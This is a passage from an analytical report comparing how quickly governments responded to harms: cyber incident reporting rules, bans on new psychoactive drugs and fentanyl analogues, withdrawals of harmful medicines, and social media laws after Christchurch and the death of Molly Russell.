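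CISA nearly met the deadline for the proposed rule, which was due by 15 March 2024 and appeared in the Federal Register on 4 April. That made the final rule due in October 2025. In August 2025 the agency delayed the final rule until May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). It then scheduled public meetings for March 2026 but had to postpone them when DHS funding lapsed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). It held meetings in June and set a new target of September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

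The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Such reviews have often taken only a few weeks, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a law firm's note. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still pending on 10 November. There was no news of its release by early December, 14 months after the deadline and during a wave of AI-assisted attacks.

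The funding lapse explains only a few months of the delay, and the size of the task probably explains more. CISA's proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, from dams to hospitals, whereas TSA's pipeline directives cover about a hundred companies, which the agency can meet one at a time. Many commenters wanted the proposal to cover fewer organisations, demand less of them and match other federal reporting rules. Those rules are awkward to match because they differ from each other. The Coast Guard wants reports "without delay" and sent to a different office, TSA's proposal allows 24 hours, and each agency defines a reportable incident differently.

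Meanwhile, Mascellino writes, CISA can require reports only from federal civilian agencies and encourages everyone else to report voluntarily. This account omits pipeline companies, which have had to report to CISA under TSA directives since May 2021. Most other critical industries have not yet had to file any reports under the law meant to shorten the detection lag.

### The four dates

The pipeline rules and the reporting law need separate columns because TSA could use powers it already had, while CISA had to wait for Congress. Intervals run from 7 May 2021. For unfinished rules, the table gives the minimum latency, counted to the last date the rule was known to be unfinished.

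| Date | Pipeline security | Incident reporting across critical industries |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 7 May 2021 | 7 May 2021 |
| First binding act | 27 May 2021, TSA issues its first directive: 20 days (required defences, 26 July 2021: 80 days) | 15 March 2022, the Act orders CISA to write a rule: 10 months (duty on companies to report: open) |
| Permanent rule | Open: proposed 7 November 2024, not adopted by 26 June 2026: more than 61 months | 15 March 2022, the same Act: 10 months |
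| Rule in operation | Open: more than 61 months | Open: under White House review on 10 November 2026: more than 66 months |

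## New drugs: synthetic street drugs and medicines found to be harmful

A new psychoactive substance is a mind-altering drug that the United Nations drug treaties do not yet control. Chemists design many of these drugs to fall just outside existing bans, and shops and websites sell them as "legal highs" until authorities ban them. Unlike the flash crash and the Colonial attack, which each required one response, new drugs require much the same response repeatedly, so we can see whether authorities get faster with practice.

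Harmful medicines pose a different timing problem because the product stays the same while evidence of harm builds up. The regulator has already approved the medicine and must decide how much evidence is enough to act.

### Mephedrone and the British ban

Mephedrone is a stimulant with effects similar to those of ecstasy and cocaine. On 22 November 2007 Finnish customs officers seized 24 capsules from a parcel marked "Plant Food". On 7 March 2008, 106 days later, Finland notified Europol, the EU's police agency, and the European Monitoring Centre for Drugs and Drug Addiction (EMCDDA), then the EU's drugs agency. Finland supplied the exact chemical structure six weeks after that, according to the *Europol–EMCDDA Joint Report on a new psychoactive substance*. The lag from first sale to notification was probably longer than 106 days, but nobody recorded when sales began.

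EU governments could now see the same warning but acted at very different speeds. Finland classed mephedrone as a medicine in September 2008, which restricted its sale. Denmark controlled it from 21 December 2008, 289 days after the notification. Sweden followed in May 2009, five months after the death of an 18-year-old woman whose blood and urine contained mephedrone and no other drug. Germany did not act until January 2010.

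Britain also had early evidence. Its national monitoring office formally reported a sample of four mephedrone capsules in October 2008, when few people there seem to have been taking the drug. British authorities made 2 seizures in 2008, 20 in the first half of 2009 and 600 in the second half. The national poisons service received no enquiries about mephedrone before May 2009, but by January 2010 its website was getting more than 450 hits a month about it. Europol and the EMCDDA counted at least 31 online shops selling the drug in December 2009 and 78 the following March.

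The ban itself came quickly. In March 2010 police linked the deaths of two young men in Scunthorpe to mephedrone, and newspapers covered the story widely. The government's expert committee, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, recommended a ban, and the Home Secretary accepted the advice in an announcement dated 30 March (Home Office's *Home Secretary bans mephedrone* (2010)). Both Houses of Parliament approved the order shortly before a general election. The Privy Council's *The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) Order 2010* (2010) is dated 12 April and took effect on 16 April. One member of the advisory council resigned, complaining that political and media pressure had hurried its work. In May toxicology tests showed that the two men had not taken mephedrone.

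The British ban came 25 months after the Finnish notification, about 18 months after the first British sample and about a month after the scandal, which turned out to have nothing to do with the drug.

The ban changed the market. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2013) cites an annual online survey of clubbers, in which the share who had taken mephedrone in the past month fell from 33.6 percent in 2010 to 25 percent in 2011. Sales moved from websites to drug dealers, and the price rose from €14.60 in 2010 to €24 in 2012. Respondents were self-selected, so the survey is weak evidence about the general population. But the share who rated mephedrone's quality as excellent fell from 60 to 7 percent within a year, which suggests that the ban disrupted supply.

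### The European procedure

The EU began monitoring new drugs jointly in 1997 and revised its procedure in 2005. The first step is early warning. *The EU Early Warning System on new psychoactive substances (NPS)*, published by the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA, the successor to the EMCDDA), explains that a national laboratory identifies an unfamiliar substance, usually in a police or customs seizure. The government then notifies the agency, which alerts the other countries.

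Most substances go no further. If one looks worrying, the drugs agency and Europol ask every member state what it knows and write a joint report. The Council, made up of national ministers, may then ask the agency's scientific committee to assess the risks. The Commission, the EU's executive, reads the assessment and either proposes a ban or explains why none is needed. Finally, ministers vote on any proposed ban, and national governments change their own laws.

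The agencies started gathering facts on mephedrone on 20 January 2010, more than 22 months after the notification. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on submitting 4-methylmethcathinone (mephedrone) to control measures* (2010) records that the Council asked for the risk assessment on 26 May. Ministers adopted the ban on 2 December 2010. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on mephedrone* (2010) reports that by then eleven member states controlled the drug under their drug laws and two under their medicines laws. A European Commission statement on the vote put the number of countries controlling it at 15, which left 12 where mephedrone was still legal.

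Even then, the evidence was limited. The Council knew of two deaths in which mephedrone appeared to be the only cause, and at least 37 more in which laboratories had found it in the body. Ministers acted as a precaution, and they noted signs that the drug was still available on the illicit market in countries that had already banned it.

A 2017 reform shortened the time limits for most of these steps. The new limits applied from 23 November 2018, according to the European Parliament's *New psychoactive substances* (2017). The EMCDDA's *New legislation published today to bring faster response to new drugs* (2017) reports that the limit for national laws fell from 12 months to six.

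| Step | Mephedrone | Limit after the 2017 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies gather facts, and the EU decides whether to assess the risks | 20 January to 26 May 2010: 126 days | Two weeks for the Commission to decide, once it has the agency's initial report |
| Scientists assess the risks | 26 May to 3 August 2010: 69 days | Six weeks |
| The EU decides on a ban | 3 August to 2 December 2010: 121 days | Two months for the Council and Parliament, once the Commission has acted |
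| Governments change national law | Up to 12 months | Up to six months |

The reform speeds up the procedure only after it has started. In mephedrone's case, 22 of the 32 months passed before anyone started it, and the new rules set no deadline for doing so. The agency, the Commission or a majority of member states can start the procedure whenever they think a substance may be dangerous enough.

In 2013 the European Commission said an EU ban took at least two years, in an announcement reprinted as IDPC's *European Commission takes decisive action on legal highs* (2013). That figure probably includes the year governments had to change their laws after the Council's decision. The Commission separately reported that getting from the launch of the procedure to the Council's decision took 15 months for BZP and 12 months for mephedrone, both stimulants. The mephedrone dates are 316 days apart,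 so the Commission seems to have rounded up.

Some outbreaks ended before such a procedure could have finished. A stimulant called 5-IT reportedly killed 24 people in four EU countries between April and August 2012. The Commission proposed a ban in June 2013, ten months after the cluster ended.

The EU's capacity was as much of a problem as its speed. According to EMCDDA and Europol, member states reported 49 new substances in 2011 and 73 in 2012. The EU banned none in those two years, and had banned nine since 1997. Even a very quick procedure would have left most new drugs to national governments if it could handle only one or two a year.

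Reform was slow as well. In September 2013 the Commission called the 2005 system "no longer fit for purpose" and proposed replacing it with one that could ban a substance within ten months. It also sought the power to withdraw the most dangerous substances from sale immediately for a year while scientists assessed them. That plan stalled, and in 2016 the Commission made a new proposal without the emergency power. The resulting rules began to apply 62 months after the 2013 proposal. They lasted until 1 July 2024, when a new regulation for the drugs agency replaced them, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2017/2101* (2017).

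### Changing the molecule

A drug law that names one molecule bans only that molecule. Many drugs have a core that produces the effect and side parts that a chemist can change without losing it. After a ban, a manufacturer changes one of these parts to make a new substance, which the law doesn't cover until its name is added to the list.

The authorities then have to start again. A laboratory must identify the new substance, doctors must see patients who have taken it, and officials must gather evidence that it is harmful. This takes time even when everyone suspects the substance is harmful, because it has no medical history. When the joint report on mephedrone appeared, researchers had published no formal studies of its effects in people or animals.

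Faster bans do less to keep legal variants off the market when manufacturers can replace banned ones quickly. Suppose authorities ban each variant *L* months after it goes on sale, and manufacturers release the next one *R* months after the ban. A legal variant is then on sale for a share *L* / (*L* + *R*) of the time. For illustration, suppose *L* is 12 and *R* is 2, which makes the share 86 percent. Halving the time to a ban reduces it only to 75 percent. If manufacturers have the next variant ready on the day of the ban, *R* is zero and a legal variant is always on sale, however fast the authorities work.

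The calculation overstates manufacturers' success in one respect, because not every variant sells. Some are weak or unpleasant, and some disappear before anyone bans them. The calculation also leaves out manufacturers who sell several variants at once.

The British order of April 2010 tried to stop sellers from switching to close substitutes for mephedrone. It banned mephedrone and any compound derived from a given core structure by any of several listed changes, with a few exceptions for medicines and substances already controlled. Sellers soon offered naphyrone, a stimulant with a larger ring system than the one the order described. Britain banned naphyrone on 23 July 2010, 98 days after the mephedrone ban took effect. The second ban was much faster than the first, presumably because officials already had the experts, the legal wording and the public's attention. The EU drugs agency (EUDA)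 is still working on mephedrone's chemical relatives, and has sent the Commission an initial report on one called NEP under the rules that replaced the 2017 reform.

### Banning fentanyl's relatives as a class

Fentanyl is a painkiller about 100 times as potent as morphine. US hospitals use it legally, but illicit laboratories abroad also make it and many chemically similar drugs. US overdose deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone rose from 5,544 in 2014 to 20,145 in the 12 months to January 2017.

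The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces federal drug law in the US, can put a substance under the strictest controls for two years if it finds an "imminent hazard to the public safety". It must give 30 days' notice and consider the pattern and extent of abuse and the risk to public health, but it can skip the longer scientific review that a permanent ban requires. Its first such order against a fentanyl variant in this period took effect on 17 July 2015.

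Each time the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) controlled one fentanyl variant, the agency explained, foreign laboratories began making others that were not yet on the list. DEA had issued six temporary orders covering nine variants since 2015, according to its notice of 29 December 2017 (*Schedules of Controlled Substances*, 2017). By 6 February 2018 the total had risen to eight orders covering 17 variants (Drug Enforcement Administration, 2018). A single order, effective on 1 February, covered seven of the additional variants.

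The order of 6 February therefore defined the banned substances by their chemical structure. It listed five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing one ring with another or swapping the group of atoms at one end. Any substance that differed from fentanyl by one or more of these changes became illegal at once, even if DEA did not know it existed. The only exceptions were approved medicines and substances that another order already covered.

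The class order reversed the usual sequence by banning variants before they appeared. In April 2019, the Drug Enforcement Administration published the names of five substances that were already illegal under the order (*Chemical names of previously controlled fentanyl related substances*, 2019). For any variant that first appeared after February 2018, the latency of the ban is zero or, strictly speaking, negative.

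On 6 November 2017, DEA wrote to the health department about its plan for the class order, which followed 92 days later. The class order came 30 months after the first order against a single variant, and this longer period is a better measure of how long DEA took to change its method. In the meantime, a US law on "analogues" let prosecutors treat a close chemical relative of a banned drug as banned if it was meant for human consumption, but they had to prove more in court than they would for a drug on the list.

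Making the class ban permanent took far longer, more than seven years from the temporary order. DEA's order was due to expire on 6 February 2020. Congress extended it that day to May 2021, and then several more times. The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) wrote the class into the statute, effective on enactment. The enactment date is 16 July 2025 in the printed law, but 17 July in the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

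The delay was partly due to a lack of evidence. The class contains thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows what many of them do. According to the Congressional Research Service, this seems to have stopped DEA from banning the whole class permanently through its ordinary procedure, so the decision fell to Congress. Legislators also disagreed about prison sentences. Some feared that people could face long mandatory terms for a substance that later proved harmless, and several rival bills offered a quick way to take such substances off the list. The Act has no such provision, but it does make it easier for scientists to study substances that are under the strictest controls.

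The delay hardly weakened enforcement, since the temporary order stayed in force throughout. Critics of the definition raise the more serious objection that it may ban inactive substances and cannot cover a dangerous opioid unrelated to fentanyl.

### Nitazenes

Chemists at a Swiss drug company developed the opioids called nitazenes in the 1950s, but none became an approved medicine. Some are stronger than fentanyl. Their core structure differs from fentanyl's, so neither the US order of 2018 nor the Act of 2025 covers them.

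European laboratories detected isotonitazene, one of the nitazenes, in April 2019. The DEA banned it temporarily in August 2020, about 16 months later, and the European Commission acted that September, after about 17 months. Mephedrone had taken 36 months from its first seizure to the EU decision, so the EU's reformed procedure was roughly twice as fast on this one comparison. Other nitazenes followed, and the DEA issued a temporary order against seven more in April 2022, which looks much like its early experience with fentanyl variants.

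Britain was much slower to ban nitazenes than mephedrone. The same advisory council recommended controlling nitazenes in July 2022, but the first ban took effect 20 months later, in March 2024, and a class-wide definition followed in January 2025. British authorities have linked nitazenes to hundreds of deaths, whereas they had not confirmed any death from mephedrone when the joint report appeared. Neither the law, which was the same in both cases, nor the scale of the harm can explain the difference in speed. Press attention is a likelier explanation, since nitazenes, unlike mephedrone, stayed off the front pages for a long time.

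The fentanyl bans may have helped push manufacturers towards nitazenes, but the dates don't prove that they did. China, where much of the supply originated, introduced its own class-wide ban on fentanyls in May 2019, a month after isotonitazene turned up in Europe.

### Two medicine disasters and the laws that followed

In the autumn of 1937 a US company, Massengill, sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. No law required the company to test the product for safety, and it did not. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

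Doctors in Tulsa alerted the American Medical Association on 11 October 1937. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard within days and sent inspectors across the country to find the remaining bottles. It had no power to seize a medicine for being deadly, but it could act against this one because the label said "elixir", which implied alcohol, and the product contained none.

President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, 257 days after the doctors' report. The act required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But Congress had been considering a bill to strengthen drug law since 1933. The deaths broke a deadlock of more than four years, so the 257 days measure how long Congress took to finish an existing bill.

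The German company Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It damaged the limbs and organs of around 10,000 babies worldwide. The company withdrew it in West Germany on 26 November 1961, under pressure from the press and from a doctor who had collected cases. Canadian pharmacies continued to sell it until March 1962.

The United States largely escaped the harm from thalidomide because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. President Kennedy nevertheless signed major amendments to the 1938 Act on 10 October 1962, 318 days after the German withdrawal and less than three months after American newspapers made thalidomide a national story in July. Once again, Congress already had a bill, which had grown out of Senate hearings on drug prices that began in 1959. Its best-known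 provision required companies to prove that a drug worked, which had little to do with the harm thalidomide did.

Britain, where thalidomide injured hundreds of children, did not pass a full licensing law until October 1968. The United States had blocked the drug, yet it legislated about six years earlier. The speed of legislation seems to have depended more on having a bill ready than on the amount of harm at home.

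### 462 withdrawn medicines

Both disasters led to a US statute within a year, but most harmful medicines never become famous. For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, medical databases and reference books for medicines withdrawn between 1950 and 2014. They found 644 candidates and excluded 182, mostly because the products were herbal, sold without prescription, or withdrawn by the company for commercial reasons.

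For each medicine, the researchers looked for the year it was launched, the year the harmful reaction was first reported in a publication, and the year the medicine was first withdrawn anywhere in the world. Because the gaps between these years varied widely, they reported medians and the range containing the middle half of cases.

| Interval | All 462 medicines: median (middle half) | Launched after 1960: median (middle half) |
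|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

The middle row is the closest to a regulator's response time. A quarter of the medicines were withdrawn within about a year of the first report, while another quarter took 15 years or more. The median alone doesn't show most of this variation, and someone who knew only the thalidomide story would expect much faster withdrawals.

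Onakpoya and colleagues found that, over the decades, harms from medicines have been reported sooner after launch. But for medicines launched after 1960, the time between a report and a withdrawal has not consistently shortened, and medicines whose harms were reported early were not withdrawn any faster after the report.

Withdrawals do seem to have become faster. From 1985 onwards, more than 80 percent came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole list. But trends by launch year can mislead, because a medicine launched in 2005 could appear in the list only if it was withdrawn by 2014. Slower withdrawals of recent medicines are therefore missing, which makes withdrawals of those medicines look faster than they are. The list also leaves out harmful medicines that have not been withdrawn at all.

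Even after those years, the best evidence before withdrawal was still case reports in 71 percent of cases. In these reports, doctors describe what happened to individual patients. The share fell from 85 percent for medicines launched in the 1950s to 35 percent for those launched since 2000, so regulators now seem to have stronger evidence when they act. Case reports are weak evidence because a patient may fall ill for reasons unrelated to the drug, and a regulator who acts on the first report will sometimes remove a useful drug.

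Withdrawals varied widely between countries. Only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. European countries averaged about six withdrawals each and African countries slightly more than one. Some of that gap may come from missing records, since more than half of African countries had no regulator's website in 2009. A country also cannot withdraw a medicine that was never sold there, and the review had no data on where each one was sold. Even so, the review measured delays only up to the first withdrawal anywhere, so it understates how long patients in other countries remained exposed. Some withdrawn medicines even appear on national lists of essential drugs (*Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*).

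The review counts withdrawals by manufacturers as well as by regulators. In West Germany, a company decided to withdraw thalidomide, which would not count as a binding act. Regulators may therefore have taken longer to act than these medians suggest, or may never have acted. They may also have acted sooner, because they often order a warning label or restrict a medicine's use long before anyone withdraws it.

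### The four dates

The intervals for mephedrone start at the Finnish notification. Fentanyl analogues have no single start date, so their intervals start at DEA's first order against one variant, in 2015. The first binding act counted for them is the first that covered the whole class. If the intervals started instead at DEA's letter of 6 November 2017, the class order would come after 92 days and the statute after 92 months.

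| Date | Mephedrone: Britain | Mephedrone: EU | Fentanyl-related substances: US |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 7 March 2008 | 7 March 2008 | 17 July 2015 |
| First binding act | 12 April 2010, order under the drug law: 25 months | 2 December 2010, Council decision: 32 months | 6 February 2018, temporary class order: 30 months |
| Permanent rule | 12 April 2010, the same order: 25 months | 2 December 2010, the same decision: 32 months | 16 July 2025, Act of Congress: 119 months |
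| Rule in operation | 16 April 2010: 25 months | 2 December 2011, deadline for national laws: 44 months | 16 July 2025: 119 months (as a temporary order from 6 February 2018: 30 months) |

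## Social media: the Christchurch livestream and harm to children

Two harms on the same social media platforms have drawn responses at very different speeds. The live broadcast of a terrorist attack in New Zealand in 2019 had an exact date and an obvious cause. Damage to children's mental health builds up over years, and researchers still argue about it. Both cases involve many of the same companies and the Australian Parliament, so comparing them is fairer than comparing a pipeline with a street drug.

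### The attack and the first three days

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and streamed 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook. According to Facebook, fewer than 200 people watched live, and the first user report came 12 minutes after the stream ended. The original had about 4,000 views before the company took it down. By then people had saved copies, and Facebook removed or blocked 1.5 million of them in the next 24 hours.

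On 18 March, three days after the attack, New Zealand's Chief Censor used an existing power over films and other publications to classify the video as objectionable. This confirmed that possessing or sharing it was a crime. The ban applied to anyone in New Zealand who had the file, and courts later jailed people for sharing it, but it imposed no new duty on Facebook.

### Australia's three-week law

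Australia, the gunman's home country, responded with a law aimed at the platforms. The government introduced the Criminal Code Amendment (Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material) Bill in the Senate on 3 April. The Senate passed it that day, and the House of Representatives passed it the next. According to Macpherson Kelley's *Australia introduces criminal sanctions for internet, content and hosting providers* (2019), it received royal assent on 5 April, 21 days after the attack, and took effect the next day.

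The Act covers recordings of terrorism, murder, attempted murder, torture, rape and kidnapping, if the perpetrator or an accomplice made them. Internet companies must remove such material "expeditiously" and must tell the Australian Federal Police about it if the violence took place in Australia. A company that fails to remove it faces a fine of up to A$10.5 million or 10 percent of its annual turnover, whichever is larger, and an individual faces up to three years in prison. The Act also lets the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, send a company written notice that it is hosting such material (Parliament of Australia, *Criminal Code Amendment (Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material) Bill 2019*, 2019). The notice makes it much harder for the company to claim in court that it did not know about the material, though it does not order the company to remove it.

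The government argued that Facebook had been too slow. Attorney-General Christian Porter called it "totally unreasonable" that the video had stayed up for well over an hour, BuzzFeed reported. The government also had a practical reason to hurry, because Parliament was in its last sitting week before a general election, and a bill that missed that week would have had to wait for months.

Lawyers objected before they had seen the bill. On 1 April Moses (2019), president of the Law Council of Australia, said in the statement *Fining companies based on annual turnover sets dangerous precedent* that the government was thinking up the law "on the run", without consulting the companies it would bind or the lawyers who would have to advise on it. Three days later, the council repeated the call for consultation in *Livestream laws could have serious unintended consequences, chilling effect on business*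 (2019). The opposition Labor party first saw the bill late on 1 April. Its legal spokesman, Mark Dreyfus, called it "clumsy and flawed" and the timetable "ridiculous", but Labor voted for the bill. The legal blog barnoldlaw, in *Criminal Code Amendment (Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material) Act 2019 (Cth)* (2019), blamed both main parties for "inept legislation" that they had passed with the election in mind.

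The critics had good reason to object to the drafting. The Act does not specify how many minutes or hours "expeditiously" allows, although the government's whole complaint was slowness. It probably would not have shortened the broadcast either. The offence requires the company to be at least aware of a serious risk that it is hosting such material, and Facebook said nobody reported the video until the stream was over. The Act also does not cover a bystander's film of the same murder.

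A more basic weakness is that Australia's Parliament passed the law in a hurry without an expiry date. When the SEC rushed out its trading pauses after the flash crash, it limited them to six months so that it would have to review them. Parliament could have done the same without delaying the law.

### How Australia has used it

The New Daily (2019) reported that the Commissioner's office received 413 reports of horrific content in the first five months. About 93 percent concerned child sexual abuse material, which the office already had other powers to remove, leaving about 29 reports of the kind of violence the Act was written for. The Commissioner issued five notices, almost all about livestreamed murders. They went mainly to fringe gore sites, many of them far-right, and recipients had not complied with two of the five by September 2019, according to HR Career's *Content crackdown backed*.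 Nobody had been prosecuted by then.

Larger companies were more cooperative. The regulator's staff told a parliamentary inquiry in November 2021 that they could often get material removed within hours by telephoning a major platform, according to ZDNet's *eSafety thinks online platforms have done well in removing abhorrent violent content*. It's hard to credit the Act with much of this, because the big platforms had their own reasons to remove a murder video, and the sites that wanted to keep such videos ignored the notices.

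The three-week law was only the first part of Australia's response. In the days after the attack, Australian internet providers blocked sites carrying the video on their own initiative, without a clear legal basis. The New Daily (2021) reported that the Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed on 23 June 2021, gave the regulator the power to have websites blocked quickly during an online crisis. The Act came 27 months after Christchurch.

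The 2019 Act passed through Parliament in two days, but reviewing it has taken longer. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Law Enforcement opened an inquiry into the Act on 14 September 2021 and tabled its report three months later (*Media Releases*, 2021). The report recommended that the government set up a forum with the people and companies affected. The Australian Government (2026) published its response in May 2026, more than four years after the report.

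### The Christchurch Call and the EU regulation

New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call in Paris on 15 May 2019, 61 days after the attack. Seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight technology companies promised to work against terrorist content online. The promises were voluntary, so the Call does not count as a binding act. It did lead the companies to turn their joint counter-terrorism forum into an independent organisation and to agree on procedures for alerting one another when an attacker is filming.

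When a gunman streamed a racist attack in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Twitch cut the broadcast within two minutes of the first shots. That was much faster than the response to the Christchurch stream in 2019, though Twitch is a different company with a much smaller audience. A copy on another site still drew more than three million views before it was removed.

The European Union adopted a binding regulation on 29 April 2021, 25 months after Christchurch. The regulation has applied since 7 June 2022. A national authority can order a company to remove terrorist content within one hour, and a company that persistently fails to comply can be fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. By the end of 2023 the Commission knew of at least 349 such orders.

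However, the Commission had proposed the regulation on 12 September 2018, six months before the Christchurch attack, in response to earlier terrorism in Europe. The 25 months are therefore the time the EU took to finish a bill it already had. Members of the European Parliament and national governments disagreed over whether companies should have to filter uploads automatically, and over whether one country could order removals in another. The final text has no general duty to filter. Unlike Australia, the EU set a removal deadline in hours and finished its argument about censorship before the law took effect.

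### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Australia's law took effect on 6 April 2019. Two days later, Britain published a discussion paper that covered terrorist videos, harm to children and many other online problems. The best-known case of such harm to children had occurred 16 months earlier.

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died on 21 November 2017. Her family then found that her Instagram account was full of posts about depression and self-harm. Few people outside the family knew of this until her father spoke to the BBC in January 2019, 14 months after her death. Within weeks, Instagram promised to remove graphic images of self-harm. On 8 April, the government published its *Online Harms White Paper*, which proposed a legal duty of care on platforms and a regulator to enforce it.

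The inquest did not finish until 30 September 2022, 58 months after Molly's death, partly because obtaining records from the platforms took so long. According to evidence at the inquest, she had saved, shared or liked about 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, of which 2,100 concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. The coroner found that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content", and that this content had contributed more than minimally to her death.

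By then the bill was in Parliament, where it faced delays and opposition. The government had published a draft in May 2021 and introduced the bill in March 2022, then paused it that summer while the Conservative party chose a new leader. Opponents feared that its rules on material that is legal but harmful to adults would lead platforms to delete lawful speech. Ministers dropped those rules in November 2022 and kept the protections for children. The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, under the fourth prime minister since the white paper was drafted.

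The platforms still had no new safety duties, because these depended on codes that Ofcom, the communications regulator, had to write, consult on and lay before Parliament. Duties concerning illegal content came into force on 17 March 2025, and those protecting children on 25 July 2025. Since then, services that allow posts encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders have had to keep children from seeing them, which often means checking users' ages.

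Britain's latency depends heavily on where the count begins. The table gives completed months.

| Clock starts | To the Act, 26 October 2023 | To the illegal-content duties, 17 March 2025 | To the child-protection duties, 25 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molly Russell's death, 21 November 2017 | 71 | 87 | 92 |
| The white paper, 8 April 2019 | 54 | 71 | 75 |
| The Act, 26 October 2023 | 0 | 16 | 20 |

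Both 20 months and 92 months are fair measures of how long the child-protection duties took. The 20-month figure covers Ofcom's work but leaves out everything Parliament and the government did beforehand, so it is a poor guide to how soon a country would respond to its next problem. The 92-month figure starts from Molly's death, a single case that became famous. Other children had presumably come to harm earlier, and the government had published a strategy paper on internet safety in October 2017, a month before she died. The white paper is probably the best of the three starting points for comparing governments, because it marks when the British government officially accepted that the problem needed a law.

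### Does social media harm children?

A legislature has to decide whether a rule for millions of children would do more good than harm, which is harder than the coroner's task of deciding what contributed to one girl's death. Research on whether such a rule would do more good than harm is divided.

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued to a wide public that social media harms children. He points out that teenage depression and self-harm rose in several countries from about 2012, when many teenagers had acquired smartphones and moved their social lives online. The timing suggests a link, but many other things changed in those years.

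Better evidence comes from Facebook's early history, when it opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compares students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it. Students did not choose when their college got access, so the comparison largely avoids the problem that unhappy people may use social media more. Mental health worsened where Facebook arrived, by about a fifth as much as it typically does after a job loss. However, the study concerns college students using a much simpler website than those 13-year-olds use now.

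On 14 September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal research from Facebook, which owns Instagram. In one survey, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Staff had shared that result inside the company in March 2020, so the detection lag for everyone outside it was 18 months. Facebook replied that on most of the problems in the survey, more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both results rely on teenagers' own judgments of how Instagram affected them, and those judgments may be wrong.

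Evidence from large samples supports the doubters. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 young people in Britain and the United States and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their well-being. Other researchers replied that the study lumps together very different activities, such as watching television and using social media, and that an average can hide serious harm to a minority. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

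These findings can all be true. Social media could have little effect on most children, help some who are isolated, and badly hurt a few who are already ill and whose feeds fill up with posts about self-harm. If so, the case for keeping certain posts away from children is much stronger than the case for keeping children off the platforms. The British Act is based mostly on the first, narrower case.

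### Why waiting may be reasonable

Disagreement over whether a technology causes harm slows regulation at several stages. Without an agreed harm, public pressure for action has to wait for a case like Molly Russell's. Drafting a bill then takes longer because anyone who doubts the harm can ask its drafters to define it. A company may later raise the dispute again in court by arguing that the law restricts speech or privacy for no proven benefit.

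Delay can still be reasonable. Suppose a rule has probability *p* of working, in which case it would prevent an amount of harm *h* each month. If it does not work, adopting it would do a total amount of harm *c*, through lost privacy, lost friendships and effort spent on the wrong remedy. On average, waiting *T* months for research that settles the question allows *p* × *h* × *T* of harm that the rule would have prevented, and avoids (1 − *p*) × *c* of harm from adopting a rule that does not work. At even odds, waiting is better if *h* × *T* is less than *c*.

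More research into whether the Christchurch broadcast was harmful would have gained nothing, and delay could at most have produced a better text. The choice between acting and waiting is closer for children, but research may never settle whether social media harms them. Surveys alone have not settled it in more than a decade, and the best test of a ban is for a country to adopt one and measure the results.

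### Australia's minimum age

Australia acted without waiting for researchers to agree. Its government promised a minimum age for social media on 10 September 2024 and set it at 16 that November. The bill entered the House of Representatives on 21 November and passed both chambers in final form on 29 November, 80 days after the promise, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* (2024). A Senate committee gave the public one day to comment and received about 15,000 submissions. A timeline by Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records the announcement, royal assent on 10 December 2024 and the start of the platforms' duty to comply a year later.

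*Social media bill rushed through Parliament* (Swinson, Creighton-Selvay and colleagues, 2024) describes the Senate's amendments as minor. One requires platforms to offer a reasonable alternative to official identity documents when they check ages.

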